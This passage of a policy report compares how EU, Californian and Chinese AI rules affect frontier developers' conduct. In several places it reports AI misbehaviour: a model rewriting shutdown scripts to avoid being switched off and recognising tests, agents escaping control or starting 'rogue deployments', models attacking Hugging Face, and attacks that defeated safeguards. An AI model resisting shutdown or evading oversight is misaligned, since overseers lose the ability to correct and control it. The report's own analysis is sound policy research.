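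The reckless company is the kind of developer that Americans for Responsible Innovation had in mind when it called for minimum standards.

The risk of writing a bad test into law is a good argument against fixed tests, but a weaker one against substantive duties in general. Article 55's testing standard rises with the state of the art, though this leaves the company with some uncertainty.

Ziosi and co-authors accept part of the case for going further. They expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety tests before allowing its release, and they do not think regulation should stop at SB 53. Much of their disagreement with advocates of substantive duties is about when governments will know enough to impose them.

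The case for a substantive duty is already strong for a model that helps with biological weapons. The harm could be enormous and irreversible, and some precautions, such as restricting access to vetted users, make sense even if nobody can measure the risk exactly. The case is weaker for a danger such as a model hiding its abilities from testers, because a regulator might not know which precaution to demand, and publishing results would do more good.

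A developer's disclosures can also support a substantive claim against it later. In its case against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew were dangerous. The state could make the same argument against a developer that had published alarming test results before a disaster. That risk might deter some recklessness, but it also gives companies a reason to describe their findings as vaguely as the ban on misleading statements allows.

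### If the company keeps the model to itself

Suppose the company cancels the launch because of the finding but lets its own researchers keep using the model. An employee could still misuse the model, or a hacker could steal its weights. Developers' best models are often internal. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, and cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

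Whether the EU's duties apply is much less certain if the model never leaves the company. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. On a quick reading, the Act does not cover a model kept inside the company.

Pistillo calls the question open but finds a good argument for applying the Act. A frontier model is of limited use to employees until the company builds it into a system with tools and permissions, such as a coding agent. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once the developer integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. If employees in Dublin used such an agent, the company could owe the duties in Article 55 even if it had no customers.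 If only employees in San Francisco used the agent and its output stayed there, the EU's claim would be much weaker.

The company could reply that the agent is exempt because it does research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because the preamble treats product-oriented research separately. An agent that helped build the company's next commercial model would be hard to present as purely scientific, especially if the legal department also used it.

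A weakness of the argument from Recital 97 is that a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Article 2 mentions putting AI systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. A court might decide that lawmakers intended this difference. Pistillo answers that the Act would then, oddly, cover weaker internal systems but miss the most capable ones.

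The rules are clearer in California, where the model still counts as a frontier model under SB 53. The company's framework must cover risks from internal use and describe how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively internally. The company would therefore violate SB 53 if it broke a promise about internal safeguards, just as it would if it broke one about release.

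The company would no longer have to publish a transparency report, because SB 53 ties that duty to making a model available to third parties. Giving outside experts access mainly to evaluate the model would not trigger the duty. The public might never learn of the finding, because the risk summary sent to the state is confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to the California Assembly analysis. The Office of Emergency Services could read the summary but would have no power under SB 53 to order the company to stop.

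The suit against OpenAI may show whether general law fills that gap. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. The state also claims, Barmann reports, that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. If California wins, developers could face court orders over models they have never released, regardless of what they commit to in their frameworks.

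In China, if the company cancels the launch, it no longer has to file, so the CAC can no longer withhold market access. An ethics committee might still have to review the project, and the Framework would still advise the company to keep sensitive biological data out of training.

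## Whether binding rules change developers' conduct more than guidance does

A rule's legal force does not reliably predict how much it changes what AI developers do. In 2025 and 2026, officials most clearly influenced releases where they controlled access to a market, even when they relied on a voluntary text. The EU and California laws have so far produced mostly documents, reports and investigations. Several Chinese developers also restricted their models or paid for outside tests, although no known Chinese rule required them to.

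### Three explanations and what they predict

There are three rival explanations for regulatory bite, the observable effect of a rule on developers:

- Developers respond to legal force. They change their conduct when a law requires it and an authority can punish them.
- Developers respond to whoever can keep their product off the market, whatever the legal rank of the text that officials apply.
- Regulators push hardest on the harms that political leaders care about most, and developers follow.

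| Instrument | If legal force matters most | If market entry matters most | If political priority matters most | Visible effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Framework | Almost no effect | None, unless officials use it in filings | Little, but more after Xi's July 2026 speech | No company known to credit it for a change |
| Chinese filing | Moderate | Strong | Strong on political content, weak on weapons | 1,245 services filed; no published weapons test |
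| Article 55 | Strong | Moderate, since the EU can recall a model but does not approve releases | Stronger after the summer's accidents | Information requests and an incident report; no fine |
| SB 53 | Moderate, since fines are small | Weak | Stronger after the Hugging Face attack | Enforceable safety frameworks; no public penalty |
| US testing scheme | Weak | Strong, because of export controls | Strong on hacking | OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 |

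### Industry pledges in China

Chinese companies have made their own safety promises. In December 2024, CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a set of AI safety commitments through an industry alliance. CAICT reports that 22 companies have signed and that, in July 2025, 18 companies described their work on risk management, model safety, data, infrastructure, transparency and frontier safety research.

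A successor came out that same month at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) carries the full text, which adds commitments on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. Companies promise to appoint a safety leader, set risk baselines, take precautions when they open-source a model, and have testers attack each model before it is released or updated.

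The new commitment on frontier risks is vague. Companies promise to study how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings, but the text does not mention biological weapons or set any threshold for stopping a release. For large models, it prioritizes testing general reasoning and performance in areas such as education, healthcare and finance. A company could therefore keep its promise on testing without testing whether its model helps people make a nerve agent.

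The pledges have not made it normal for Chinese developers to publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises research by SemiAnalysis on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

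The count starts in 2021, before the pledges, so it is a poor measure of what they changed. It also leaves out tests whose results are unpublished. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

State-backed testers have the same disclosure problem. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests of Chinese models have found high risks, but it has anonymised most of the results, so customers cannot use those results to avoid a dangerous product. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT expanded its benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Chinese developers now have a voluntary test for some dangers that the published filing test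 omits.

### What Chinese developers did in 2026

Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners would evaluate the model during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking.

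Moonshot AI went further in October by limiting the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to a company announcement carried in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It had removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these limits. It still outperformed Moonshot's previous model, so the company slowed the growth of this ability without reversing it.

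In August, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). In October, its research unit, Seed, announced its own department, Alignment & Preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* reports that the department's work will include preventing risks from advanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Seed planned to recruit ten researchers and give the team computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models (AsiaOne, *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether Seed's department can delay a release.

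None of these companies is known to have cited the Framework as its reason. Z.ai cited its model's hacking ability. Moonshot said it did not want to publish open weights that would push cyber capabilities beyond what already existed. Seed said that safety would determine whether companies could deploy models at scale, which is both a commercial and a moral reason.

The guidance could still have influenced the companies despite their silence, because employees who helped TC260 draft it may have absorbed its advice on open models. But Z.ai announced its delay a month before version 3.0 came out, so the timing gives little support for a direct link.

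The prospect of a binding rule may have influenced Moonshot. A week before its announcement, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws automatically. Filtering the data and training such a large model almost certainly took longer than a week, so the decision almost certainly came before the draft was published, though Moonshot may have known earlier that controls were coming.

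### Outside tests of Chinese and Western models

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor compares models from different countries. Its first report, from 2025, covered 15 developers and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model's risk index combines its dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can score lower than a weaker model with few.

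*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk index reached by any model rose in a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early for cyberattacks and then fell.

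Legal penalties are unlikely to explain this pattern. When GPT and Claude received their low scores, SB 53 was not yet in force and the Commission could not yet enforce Article 55. The three Chinese families improved on cyber risk although no Chinese law required this.

Later results were less encouraging. According to the headlines of Concordia AI's updates, safeguards against misuse improved in early 2026 but safety against loss of control stagnated, and risk indices had risen severalfold by August. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in its methods may explain part of the increase.

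The most detailed public test of a Chinese model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), came out on 26 November. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings. The assessment compares the model with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's model was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help people find and exploit security flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

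The model's safety depended heavily on how people ran it. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without additional guardrails, and in 12% with them. When testers adapted their attacks to get past its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, so the 40% figure may not match its behaviour in normal use.

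EU law may have influenced this assessment more than Chinese guidance did. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, and the five areas closely match the risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must examine, including harmful manipulation. The AI Office had also selected Concordia for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. However, DeepSeek has not publicly linked the test to the EU, and the categories are common in safety research. If companies outside Europe are adopting the EU's list of risks to prepare for its market, Article 55 is changing their conduct in a way that cannot be measured by counting fines.

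### Western practices before and after the laws

The main practices that SB 53 requires are older than the law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which METR compares developers' safety frameworks as they stood in August 2025, found that they shared plans for testing models, overseeing compliance and updating the policies. By November, at least 12 companies had such frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

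An earlier voluntary promise helps explain that growth. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including OpenAI, Google and Meta promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Lee notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

Testing had also spread before California's SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that more companies were testing for frontier risks internally and externally, although its reviewers considered the outside reviews far from independent. xAI and Z.ai had both begun to share more about how they assess risk. Only xAI was about to face SB 53, so the law is not a good explanation for a change both companies made at about the same time.

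If a law requires ten developers to publish safety frameworks and seven have already done so, the law can explain at most three new frameworks. It may also stop some of the seven from withdrawing theirs, but researchers cannot observe withdrawals that never happened. They also cannot assume that everything developers did before a law took effect was voluntary, because developers may already have been preparing to comply. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, which gave developers more than a year to prepare for Article 55.

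Some changes after the rules took effect are easier to attribute to law. California receives confidential summaries of how developers assess the risks of internal use, and OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission in September 2026. Neither authority would have had a right to these documents without SB 53 and the AI Act. OpenAI also had to defend the exact wording of its safety framework in February, because violating the framework could now lead to a penalty.

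At the same time, developers weakened some of their most important promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some made their restraint depend on what competitors did. SB 53 may have encouraged this by penalizing broken promises, but OpenAI had already added a clause about competitors in April 2025, five months before the governor signed the bill. Competition is therefore at least part of the explanation.

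Developers also accepted scrutiny that SB 53 does not require. Between March and June 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which the agents would run without humans knowing. Meta took part even though it had refused to sign the EU's Code.

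### How well the explanations fit

Any conclusion is tentative because regulators have taken few enforcement actions and much of the relevant conduct is secret. If the AI Office persuaded a developer to delay a model during private compliance talks, the public might see only a later launch date. Chinese officials might likewise have asked for changes to a model before accepting its filing. The companies' products also differ, so the same danger may call for different precautions. Z.ai and Moonshot publish weights that nobody can withdraw, while OpenAI can quickly change a model on its own servers.

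Legal force best explains why developers disclose information. They file reports and answer regulators' questions because the law requires it, and the large gaps in Chinese disclosure show what can happen without such a duty. But legal force poorly explains developers' decisions about releasing models. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in response to a request, and to get through filing, Chinese companies follow a standard that is only recommended. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June could be explained by either legal force or market control, because the export letter was a binding order backed by the power to cut off foreign users.

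Control over market entry explains those release decisions. It has also affected products already available. Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* cites a report that Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store in 2023, shortly before the rules on generative AI took effect. Market control explains the conduct of Z.ai and Moonshot less well, because the filing rules do not mention publishing a model's weights. It also does not explain METR's access to internal models, since the companies were not seeking approval for a product.

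Political priorities help explain how officials use their control. The CAC's published filing test, for example, focuses on political content rather than weapons. Lee argues that Chinese companies usually worry more about political content than about future dangerous capabilities, because a content violation could threaten their business. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. The essay began with hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to divide society.

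This explanation also fits the attention to hacking in both countries. The US scheme measures cyber capabilities, and the restrictions by Z.ai and Moonshot concerned the same danger. But both companies had just built models that were unusually good at hacking, so they might have acted even if no politician had mentioned the subject. The explanation fits loss of control less well, because Xi spoke about it in July 2026 but no compulsory test for it had followed by December. Political attention may need more time to produce rules, or Xi's concern may have mattered less to officials than his speech suggested.

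Market control explains changed releases better than any other single factor, but it does not predict which danger officials will address. Chinese developers' voluntary restraint fits none of the three explanations well. These developers may have feared causing a disaster, worried about their reputation abroad or hoped to sell to cautious businesses, but their public statements do not show which motive mattered most.

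### Is Chinese AI regulation lenient in practice?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in early 2024 that China's AI laws were less strict than they looked. She wrote that they offered "little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly signalled that the government wanted the industry to grow. Zhang acknowledged that security assessments amounted to a licensing requirement, but argued that the government had strong reasons not to regulate harshly. It invested in AI companies, supplied them with data and bought their products. The economy was weak, American chip controls had intensified the technological rivalry, and AI had not yet become a serious threat to social or political stability.

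The history of the generative AI rules supports her. Officials first drafted a requirement that all training data comply with China's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that the requirement would have set Chinese companies back by months and that the government never put it into effect. The filing standard now allows a small share of illegal or harmful content in training data.

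China has also been lenient towards open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that the government sees them as a hedge against American chip controls and a way to spread Chinese technical standards abroad. The government may introduce graded rules for their risks. For now, a developer can publish a powerful model's weights without passing any known test for dangerous capabilities.

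Her argument fits later events less well for harms that officials already take seriously. Since she wrote, China has required labels on AI-generated content, banned virtual partners for minors, raised the fines in its Cybersecurity Law and run a campaign against abuses of AI. Her description of China's regulation as "lenient" still fits frontier risks well, but it is misleading for chatbots that discuss Chinese politics.

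Zhang also warned that leniency could let regulation fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters. The best-known accidents of 2026 involved American developers. One of these developers was already subject to California's SB 53 when its models attacked Hugging Face. No comparable accident at a Chinese laboratory is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence against her warning, because no known Chinese rule clearly requires a developer to report that its own model escaped during a test.
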